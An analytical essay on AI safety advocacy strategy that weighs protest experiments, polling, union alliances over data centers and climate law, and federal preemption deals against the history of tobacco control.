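Leicht's main concern is what officials think, and two Belgian experiments tested politicians directly. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave persuaded 269 national and regional politicians, 65 percent of those they contacted, to watch invented television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. They made 32 versions of the report, each about a minute long, and showed each politician two that were opposite in every respect. After each one, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the issue interested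 them, how far they agreed with the demonstrators, and whether they would act on it, for example by asking a question in parliament.

| What changed in the report | Interest in the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: over 5,000 people and more than expected, instead of about 500 and fewer than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity: one clear message, instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
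| Worthiness: calm behavior, instead of broken windows and arrests | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Commitment: another protest planned, instead of none | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A protest with all the favorable features scored 6.4 for agreement, and one with none of them scored 5.3. That 1.1-point difference is fairly large for a one-minute report on a subject where most politicians had firm views. Prior opinions made a difference more than five times as large, with scores ranging from 2.4 for the least sympathetic kind of politician to 8.6 for the most sympathetic. Left-wing and right-wing politicians responded to the protest features in much the same way.

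Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, gave 1,003 local politicians written scenarios and found that they were most responsive to peaceful protests. She had argued that politicians respond to protests they expect their voters to support.

The figures on size are discouraging for AI campaigners. The highest count for any of their marches, about 1,000 people in London in November, is much closer to the weak version of the Belgian report than to the strong one. The organizers of the proposed Washington march seem right to hold out for a huge crowd. Unity counted for about as much as size, so an organizer who grows a march from 500 people to 5,000 by welcoming every complaint about technology may lose as much from disunity as she gains from size. Marchers with different grievances need not weaken the signal if they all make the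 same demand.

Wouters and Walgrave compared politicians' responses to different protests, and every report they showed the politicians included a protest. Their results therefore can't show whether a march of 500 is better than no march, which is the choice a small group faces. They measured what politicians in one country said they would do about one issue, and didn't ask whether the protest changed anyone's opinion of the experts working on that issue.

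### What warnings about AI do

Some researchers on bias and labor fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. If so, PauseAI's message would hurt the coalition's allies even if its marches were polite. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophe, AI's present effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

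That is good evidence about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, points out that it is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose.

Another worry is that warnings of extinction don't move people to act. In March 2026, the researchers who had surveyed Britons about Just Stop Oil reported a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition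 for AI regulation.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. An advocate writing in 2026 cited the survey to claim that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as warnings of extinction became more common. The advocate did not give the wording of the questions or say whether people in the same countries answered both times, so differences in wording or sample could account for much of the drop. The same survey reportedly found that 70 percent of people want humans kept in control of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a public that has stopped caring about control. It would be a mistake to base a strategy on the reported drop.

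The two message experiments suggest that warnings of extinction do little damage to other causes but are poor at recruiting, so a movement that wants members would do better to start from harms people can already see. Leicht would answer that members who join over water bills will want the movement to keep focusing on that issue.

### Agreement and votes

Americans agree about AI rules to a degree that is rare in their politics. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91 percent wanted guardrails, 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life. Almost nobody opposes guardrails in the abstract, so Gallup asked a harder question in 2025. It found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

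The 91 percent agreement in the poll puts little pressure on a legislator unless some people will change their vote over the issue. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, and 270,000 of them want AI rules that the incumbent opposes. She would otherwise win by 12,000 votes. If 1 percent of all voters switch from her to her opponent over the issue, 3,000 votes move and she still wins by 6,000. If 3 percent switch, she loses by 6,000.

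The best figures for this second quantity disagree. AI ranked low in the large survey earlier in 2026, while more than half of voters in the November exit poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence. The exit poll question included data centers, which had been on many local ballots, and it let people call any number of issues crucial, whereas a ranking forces them to choose. Some of the gap may also be a real increase over the year. Neither figure shows how many people would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over the testing of frontier models, but I would guess very few.

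Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, in *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, expected protest to have little direct effect on what legislatures discuss, but to amplify concerns the public already has. That would make protest useful to campaigners for AI rules, because most people already support rules and campaigners need more of them to care enough to act. The danger is that news coverage gives both parties a reason to take sides, which could erode the 91 percent agreement.

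### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Simpson and colleagues warned that the benefit to moderates could shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the moderates and the extremists are one group. British ministers tried this. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and newspapers emphasised that Dale Vince, a green-energy businessman, had given money to both. Labour's leaders called the protesters "pathetic" and kept their policy of ending new oil and gas licences, and the party won the 2024 election. Its win shows that a party can survive the accusation, but not that a shared donor is harmless, because Labour had many other advantages that year.

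AI safety groups would find the separation harder. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence and a global slowdown. Both also signed the September letter to senators, the Center through its Action Fund. The extreme demand and the moderate one come from the same groups, so opponents can connect them without tracing donations.

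Money adds to the problem because a few donors pay for much of the specialist work, and reporters and companies already look into who they are. PauseAI has so little money that it is hard to present as the protest arm of a billionaire's network, but that would change if the large safety foundations began to fund it. The foundations could reduce the risk by publishing their grants, and specialist groups could say openly which of the protesters' demands they reject. Simpson and colleagues thought that such open distancing might increase the benefit to moderates, though they did not test it.

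As long as AI protests stay peaceful, a blurred line between protesters and expert advocates probably harms the experts little, because opponents have little misconduct to blame them for. One violent act by someone with ties to a protest group could change that quickly.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nearly all of these experiments concern climate, animals or asylum, and most measured attitudes within minutes. A direct test on AI would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a peaceful march, a blocked office entrance, an office entrance blocked by a group that shares a donor with a specialist nonprofit, or no protest at all. A week later, in what looked like a separate survey, they would ask everyone how much they trusted the nonprofit and whether they supported its bill. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take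 about 800 people per version, or 3,200 in all.

Legislators' offices are harder to study, but Kalla and Broockman's experiment on donors shows how to do it. A protest group could list about 190 congressional offices and randomly choose half to get a rally outside their district office. A few weeks later, a specialist group with no public connection to the protesters would ask all 190 for a meeting. If about 40 percent of offices normally agree to meet, a test of that size could detect only a change of roughly 20 percentage points or more. A later test on state legislators, of whom there are more than 7,000, could detect much smaller changes.

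A clear drop in acceptances after the rallies would support Leicht on the point he cares about most and give donors good reason to avoid protest. A clear rise would mean that specialist groups have been turning down useful help.

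## Do alliances hold when jobs are at stake? Evidence from the environmental movement

Safety advocates also disagree about whether a union will stay in an alliance once the alliance's demands threaten its members' jobs, and experiments on how people react to protests can't show who is right. Supporters of a broad alliance expect shared demands to hold it together, while skeptics expect each partner to leave when it gets a better offer. American unions and environmental groups have had to decide whether to stay in such alliances several times since 2006.

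### Steelworkers and the 2010 climate bill

In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, founded the BlueGreen Alliance. They had already opposed trade agreements together, because factories that moved abroad to escape American pollution rules took steelworkers' jobs with them. The union also stood to gain from clean energy, since a wind turbine's tower is mostly steel. Other unions and environmental groups joined, including the Laborers, a union of construction workers.

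The alliance's first big campaign was for a national limit on greenhouse gases. Under the bill that the House passed in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, the government would have set a yearly limit on emissions, issued permits up to that limit, and let companies trade them. The bill would have given away most of the permits at first and reserved up to 15 percent for industries such as steel that use a lot of energy and compete with imports. The Steelworkers supported the bill, but Senate leaders dropped it in July 2010 without a vote.

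In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Skocpol blamed the environmental groups' strategy for the climate bill's failure. The bill grew out of the US Climate Action Partnership, in which groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund negotiated with General Electric, Duke Energy and other large companies. The groups expected that a deal acceptable to business would win over some Republican senators. But Republican voters, activists and broadcasters had been turning against climate policy since about 2007, and by 2009 a senator who backed the deal risked a primary challenge, which outweighed the benefit of business support. The environmental groups had money for lobbying and advertising but no local organizations to match the roughly one thousand groups formed by the conservative Tea Party movement. Campaigners for health reform had built a field network in the states, and their bill passed the same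 Congress.

Skocpol also thought the climate bill gave ordinary people nothing they could see. She preferred a plan like the one Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced in 2009, under which the government would have sold the permits and returned three-quarters of the money to residents in equal shares.

The climate writer Joe Romm replied that Skocpol had let President Obama off too lightly, because the White House put health reform first and never really fought for the climate bill. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the administration matters more than any lobby gives his argument some support. Skocpol doubted that presidential speeches would have moved Republicans who were set on opposing Obama. One failed bill can't settle this, especially one that also faced a recession and reluctant Democrats from coal states. But it does show that a bill can fail even when a union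 stays loyal to the end. The safety coalition should find Skocpol's account uncomfortable, because the coalition also has a few large donors, a friendly company and few local members.

### The Keystone XL pipeline

The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from the Canadian tar sands toward refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. In 2010 its builder, TransCanada, signed an agreement to hire members of the Laborers and other construction unions. The State Department later estimated that construction would employ the equivalent of about 3,900 people for one year, and that the pipeline would provide about 50 jobs once the oil was flowing. This work was worth more to the Laborers than anything the BlueGreen Alliance could offer them. Two transit workers' unions, whose members would get none of the work, opposed the pipeline.

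President Obama refused a permit for the Keystone XL pipeline in January 2012, and several unions in the BlueGreen Alliance joined environmental groups in welcoming the decision. The Laborers' union left the alliance within days, even though the alliance had taken no position on the pipeline. The union's president, Terry O'Sullivan, denounced "job killers like the Sierra Club".

The split did less damage than O'Sullivan's language suggests. The Steelworkers stayed in the alliance, which later campaigned for labor standards in climate policy. Environmental groups also defeated the pipeline, with ranchers and Native American tribes along the route as their main allies. President Biden canceled its permit on his first day in office in 2021.

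### A climate law with wages in it

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 paid companies to build clean energy instead of charging them for pollution, and it tied the payments to labor standards. A company that built a large solar farm could claim a tax credit worth 6 percent of the cost, or 30 percent if it paid the area's prevailing wages and gave apprentices a set share of the hours. On a $100 million project, meeting the standards raised the credit from $6 million to $30 million, so if it added $5 million to the wage bill, the company still came out $19 million ahead. Companies got a larger credit for using American steel or building in places that had lost coal jobs.

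These payments won support from people climate policy had usually threatened. In December 2021 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote Democrats needed, rejected an earlier version of the bill. The United Mine Workers, a coal miners' union, publicly asked him to reconsider. The rejected bill would have extended the tax that funds benefits for miners with black lung disease and subsidized factories in the coalfields. Manchin agreed to a smaller bill the next summer, and it passed without a Republican vote. He had many reasons for changing his mind, and the union may not have been the main one, but no coal union had lobbied a coal-state senator for the 2009 climate bill in this way.

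The act's supporters hoped that factories and jobs would protect it after a change of government. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law creates supporters or opponents who then affect whether it survives. By August 2024, E2, a business group that favors clean energy, had counted 334 major projects announced since the act passed. Republican House districts had 85 percent of the planned investment and 68 percent of the expected jobs.

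The test came in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and needed money for tax cuts. Their budget law, signed on July 4, treated the subsidies very differently.

| Subsidy | Main recipients | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Car buyers | Ended in September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Homeowners | Ended in December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Developers, construction workers | Only for projects begun by July 4, 2026, or running by the end of 2027 |
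| New nuclear, geothermal and battery plants | Utilities, construction workers | Kept in full for projects begun by 2033 |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Manufacturers | Mostly kept, but ended for wind parts after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Oil, gas and industrial companies | Kept |

Congress's tax staff estimated the savings at roughly $500 billion over ten years. The Tax Foundation, a research group, had estimated that repealing all the act's energy credits would save about $850 billion, so Congress took back somewhat more than half of that amount.

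The jobs created by the Inflation Reduction Act gave it only weak protection. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to protect the act's energy credits. In May the House passed, by a single vote, a bill that cut the credits more sharply than the final law did, and none of the 21 voted against it. Construction unions fought harder. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, called the Senate's draft "the equivalent of terminating more than 1,000 Keystone XL pipeline projects". The Senate then dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar farms and gave developers a year to start building, instead of the House's 60 days. Republican senators from states with wind farms pushed for the same changes, so the unions were only partly responsible.

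The defense was so limited for several reasons. Many of the promised factories hadn't opened, and people don't usually write to Congress about a job they may get in 2027. In a Washington Post poll a year after the act passed, 71 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Republican members were also voting on one package that contained most of their president's agenda. Payments seem to keep an ally loyal and can improve a bad bill, but three years of them weren't enough to overcome a united government of the other party.

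### Data centers as the new Keystone

AI divides unions much as the pipeline did, but far more money is at stake. Excluding data centers, private spending on nonresidential construction was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In July, data centers accounted for all of the sector's growth. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. McGarvey's federation, which unites 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement in April for the Michigan campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building.

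The companies get political help in return. According to Fortune (2026), unions answer complaints about noise, water and electricity bills more bluntly than technology executives usually dare. Some unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers (Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*).

Unions whose members would not build data centers have less to lose by opposing them. The American Association of University Professors has endorsed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data-center construction. *AAUP Backs AI Data Center Moratorium* says a national nurses' union had already endorsed the bill. In August, a political coordinator for the Virginia electricians defended data centers in the New York Times. The president of an office workers' union replied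 in the Guardian that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible.

Teachers' unions are harder to classify. The American Federation of Teachers has a program with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders presented his bill, then said that her union did not support a national moratorium. But teachers' unions also helped launch the Guardrails Alliance super PAC, so working with these companies has not kept the unions out of AI politics.

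Two smaller cases suggest that construction unions will accept regulation of data centers as long as they don't lose the work. In Maine, they supported a bill to study limits on data centers but withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban on new ones. The governor then vetoed the bill, as E&E News reported in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. In January 2026, McGarvey's federation, NABTU, endorsed Senator Chris Van Hollen's bill to regulate data centers and thanked him for "prioritizing worker protections" (NABTU 2026).

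### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress gave the construction unions a much bigger win at the end of 2026 by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act covers permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including data centers and the gas plants, wind farms and power lines that supply them. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

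The act shortens federal environmental reviews, which can delay a big energy project by four years or more, and limits the time for challenging an approval in court (McIntosh, 2026, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*). It encourages regional planning of power lines and requires data centers to pay for the transmission and infrastructure needed to meet their electricity demand. It will also let companies sue the government for damages over some permit denials, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped pass the act, said that it would "impose heavy costs on data centers" and "create loads of union jobs". The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the act would save the average household only $50 to $78 a year on electricity by 2040.

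Unions split over the Senate's bipartisan permitting reform bill. The AFL-CIO, the building trades federation and the Teamsters supported it, as did the electricians, ironworkers, boilermakers, laborers and plumbers. The National Education Association, the flight attendants and the West Coast dockworkers opposed it, as did a union of Environmental Protection Agency employees, whose statement appears in Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026). Journalists described labor's position in opposite ways, each accurate for some unions. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) puts unions and clean-energy companies on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other, while Oil & Gas Watch lists labor groups among the opponents.

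On the day of the House vote, the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) gave members a script for calling Congress in support of the bill. The script said that delays stall "the projects that put Boilermakers to work". Most environmental groups opposed the bill. The Sierra Club wanted to wait for the Democratic Congress that takes office in January. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), from an institute that studies AI's social effects, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry and said that it preempts the few powers that local, state and tribal governments have over technology companies. A month earlier, nearly every local ballot measure against data centers had passed.

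Many of the same unions had been united on AI a year before. When the industry's allies tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the 2025 defense bill, the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members against it on behalf of all 64 of its unions. The dockworkers' union, which belongs to no federation, argued in its own letter that the ban had no national security justification (ILWU, 2025). The flight attendants and the boilermakers had both signed the AFL-CIO's earlier letter against the June moratorium. In 2026 the boilermakers supported the jobs act and the flight attendants opposed it.

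The difference is that a ban on state AI laws would have hurt every union and helped none, while the jobs act benefits the building trades and does little for flight attendants. Money doesn't explain every choice. The dockworkers, who have a long left-wing tradition, gained nothing from opposing the act, and faster permits don't threaten teachers' jobs. Unions seem to follow their beliefs unless their members have a lot at stake, in which case they protect their members' jobs. A union's support for state laws on frontier models therefore gives the safety coalition little evidence of whether it would back a bill that slowed construction.

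The AFL-CIO backed the jobs act although some of its unions opposed it. *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the building trades as one of the federation's largest members and among the most vocal supporters of data centers. A safety group that wants the AFL-CIO's help therefore needs the building trades to at least stay neutral.

### Safety measures that could pay unions

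The safety coalition's main demand, independent testing of frontier models, doesn't directly threaten construction jobs. The coalition could probably keep the building trades neutral by leaving limits on data centers out of its bills. That would disappoint the nurses, the professors and the residents who voted against data centers, as well as some safety advocates, who want such limits because less computing power would slow AI down. Neutrality is also much less than the support the miners gave in 2021. To get that kind of support, the coalition would have to offer unions something of their own in a safety law.

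Unions want bargaining rights most. The Economic Policy Institute's November 2026 brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union and bargain. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. Adding a similar measure to a bill on frontier models would expand the fight from a handful of developers to nearly every large employer, and the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. A narrower version would be easier to pass. Congress could give employees of frontier developers the right to elect safety representatives, who could see test results and speak to the regulator. This would serve safety directly but cover only a few thousand people, most of whom don't belong to a union.

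Inspection jobs fit the coalition's aims better. Federal law requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, and lets a representative of the miners accompany the inspector without losing pay. A law on frontier AI could place permanent inspectors in each company. But 40 inspectors at each of five developers would make only 200 jobs. The Laborers' union has 540,000 members (LIUNA, 2026), so 200 jobs would not win its support even if its members got all of them. Government employees' unions might care more, since their members would do the inspecting.

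Construction unions would gain more from security rules. Many safety advocates want developers to protect their models from theft, which requires hardened buildings, controlled entrances and separate networks. Congress could require prevailing wages for that work. It could also have copied the climate law's method by reserving faster permits for companies that accept outside testing and pay union-level wages. But the jobs act has already given developers the faster permits, and its main condition for data centers concerns electricity costs. Safety groups will find it much harder to add a testing rule now that the unions and the companies have what they wanted.

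A fund for workers would reach many more people. In September Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, both endorsed it (Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Few AI proposals in Congress have had both leaders' support.

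Such a fund could also give unions a reason to oppose safety rules. Suppose it collects 1 percent of AI companies' sales, or $3 billion a year on sales of $300 billion. If a regulator held back a new model and sales fell by 5 percent, the fund would lose $150 million, leaving less for the training programs that unions run. A fixed annual fee for each company would avoid this problem. Building trades unions have a similar reason to oppose safety rules even without a fund, because every new data center adds to the number of members who depend on the next one. Mills Rodrigo points out that union members also have retirement savings in a stock market that AI companies have pushed up.

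All of these additions take time from the coalition's few bill drafters, and each brings opponents who do not object to testing itself. The 2025 repeal ended the credit for electric cars and kept the one for carbon capture. This suggests another danger, that Congress can keep the parts of a law with powerful supporters and drop the rest. If a law paired a worker fund with model testing, a later Congress could keep the fund and repeal the tests, and the unions might accept that. A wage standard for inspectors or for the builders of secure sites would be harder to separate from the safety rules, because the unions could keep those jobs only if the inspections and security rules stayed too.

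## Partial deals with industry: evidence from tobacco control

Safety advocates disagree about how much to concede to AI companies to get a safety law passed. Some would accept an incomplete deal now and try to improve it later, while others would hold out for a better one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a concrete deal. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required outside audits of frontier developers under federal rules and, in exchange, stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

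### The June offer and its critics

The draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The center's authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

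States could still regulate how companies release AI and how people use it, and would keep their general laws on matters such as civil rights and copyright, but they would lose any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which sounds gentler than preempting them. But the bill made no distinction between federalizing and preempting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

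Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. Days before the draft appeared, his group had started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

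The June letter that Check My Ads published gave the fullest argument. Its signatories thought that development and use could not be kept separate in practice. If a state bans a chatbot from explaining how to build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model differently, and training is development. Companies could therefore challenge almost any state AI law in court, and an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case she would have won. The signatories also said the draft would not force any company to make its product safe or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

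Bullock (2026), a friendlier critic and a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reached the same verdict on the draft as written. *Congress Should Do Something* called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced. Illinois's new law requires audits, but its standards are vague and developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The federal center could write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. But Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate.

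In his view, the greatest loss would be laws that states had not yet written. The risks will probably grow through 2029, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace only state rules on those subjects. He thought most AI safety groups would accept that too, or at least stop fighting the bill.

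The draft had little support elsewhere. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", and the technology trade group NetChoice worried that audits would expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

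### What the refusal led to

Leicht liked the draft, though he doubted it could have passed. He objected to how the safety groups fought it. One of the ads against Trahan ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and the campaign left out the audits. He thought a legislator who cares about frontier safety, disagrees with the coalition on copyright or privacy, and is willing to trade might expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it" and make no offer.

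He attributed the refusal to the coalition's dependence on allies who would reject any such trade, and to its belief that waiting would bring a better deal.

Seven weeks later the offer came back in a better form. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with the same four colleagues who had joined them in June, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* announced. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, lists the changes:

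- Preemption now covered only transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which is close to Bullock's one-to-one trade.
- Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, for 45 days at first and 90 more in a final order.
- The protections for whistleblowers disappeared, and the new office in charge received no money.

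The analysis also warned that the text would leave the preemption in place even if a court struck down the federal duties. The states would then have given up their laws and received nothing in return.

Several critics of the draft changed their minds. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Bullock called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's general counsel called it a step in the right direction. Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, praised the bill's emergency powers and independent oversight.

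Refusal deserves only part of the credit. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited the comments of researchers and advocates. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had also become public that week, and Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, mentioned it in her statement. Sending in detailed corrections may have done more than buying ads. Trahan's office did not include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which bought the ads, among the supporters it quoted.

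More senior legislators made the next attempt. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a bill that Hill sources considered the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Cruz had led the fight for the 2025 moratorium. The new draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, voiced concerns almost at once (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Nobody had introduced the bill by September 29,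 when Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled.

Leicht's fear that nobody would make another offer has not come true. According to Transformer's survey of the leading bills, by December none of the three strongest proposals in Congress, including Trahan's revised bill, would override stronger state laws. Holding out has therefore improved the proposed terms, but it has not produced a federal law. Leicht could add that an unknown number of legislators stayed away.

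### Smoke-free towns and preemption

American campaigners against smoking made the same kind of choice several times, long enough ago that the results are known. In an early bargain in 1965, Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs but barred the federal government and the states from requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements until July 1969. As that date approached, Congress wrote a new law that took cigarette ads off television and radio but permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The Supreme Court relied on that clause in 2001 to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette ads near schools, and Congress did not loosen it until 2009. Congress had replaced a four-year preemption with a broader one that lasted about forty years, which is a reason to doubt that the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would have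 held.

Anti-smoking campaigners had more success with local governments than with statewide votes. California voters rejected statewide limits on smoking in 1978 and 1980, when cigarette companies heavily outspent the supporters, and activists then turned to city councils. By the late 1980s, roughly 400 communities had smoking rules. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995, when he was dying of cancer, that "we could never win at the local level" because the activists were the council members' friends and neighbors. The industry's first priority was therefore to have smoking rules set by the federal government or, failing that, by the states.

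The tobacco industry's usual method was a weak state law that barred towns from passing stronger ones. Legislators who voted for it could say they had voted to restrict smoking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states that still blocked local smoking rules in government offices, private workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 five years later. States can repeal these preemption laws, but in many cases winning repeal took health groups a decade or two.

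In 1994 California considered two measures to preempt local smoking rules. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, led the funding of a ballot measure that would have replaced them with a weaker state standard, and 71 percent of voters rejected it. The legislature had just passed a law that replaced local rules with a nearly complete ban on indoor smoking at work. Some health advocates disliked the override, but the law made restaurants smoke-free in 1995 and bars in 1998, well before most American towns would have acted. Preemption did little harm there because the state law was about as strong as the best local rules it displaced, which is Bullock's condition for preemption in AI.

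### What state coalitions achieved

The value of leaving states free to act depends on what they do with that freedom. The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) provides a rare measurement of this. From 1991 to 1999 the National Cancer Institute, working with the American Cancer Society, paid health departments in 17 states roughly $1 million a year each to build coalitions against smoking. After two years of planning, the coalitions worked more on policy than on helping individual smokers quit. They sought smoke-free public places, higher cigarette prices, limits on advertising and stricter controls on sales to minors.

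In the final evaluation, published in 2003, Stillman, Hartman and colleagues used national surveys to compare changes in smoking in the 17 ASSIST states with changes in the other 33 states and the District of Columbia. Smoking among adults fell by about 0.6 percentage points more in the ASSIST states, a small but statistically significant difference. The evaluators estimated that a nationwide program would have meant 1.2 million fewer smokers.

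The states had competed for the contracts, so those that won may already have been more willing to act. But the comparison group included California, which was spending far more on its own program out of a tobacco tax, and this probably biased the results in the other direction. The companies took the coalitions seriously enough to file public-records requests and accuse health departments of using federal money for illegal lobbying, which took up staff time.

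ASSIST measured the effects of lasting organization more directly than any study of AI politics has. It is good evidence for funding state coalitions, but weaker evidence against making any federal deal, because a federal law could have left these coalitions alone.

### The 1997 settlement and the bill that failed

The cigarette companies negotiated because states were suing them. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued in 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers, and about 40 states had followed by the middle of 1997. On June 20 of that year, the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national settlement. Parts of it needed an act of Congress, especially a promise to protect the companies from most future lawsuits.

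| | 1997 proposal | 1998 Senate bill | Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | 2009 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | $516 billion over 25 years | $206 billion over 25 years | Yearly fees to fund the regulator |
| Power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over cigarettes | Yes, but no ban on nicotine for at least 12 years | Yes | None | Yes, but no power to ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine |
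| Legal protection for companies | No class actions or punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly cap on payouts | A yearly cap, until the Senate removed it | An end to the states' own suits only | None |
| Outcome | Never became law | Died in June 1998 | Took effect in 46 states | Took effect |

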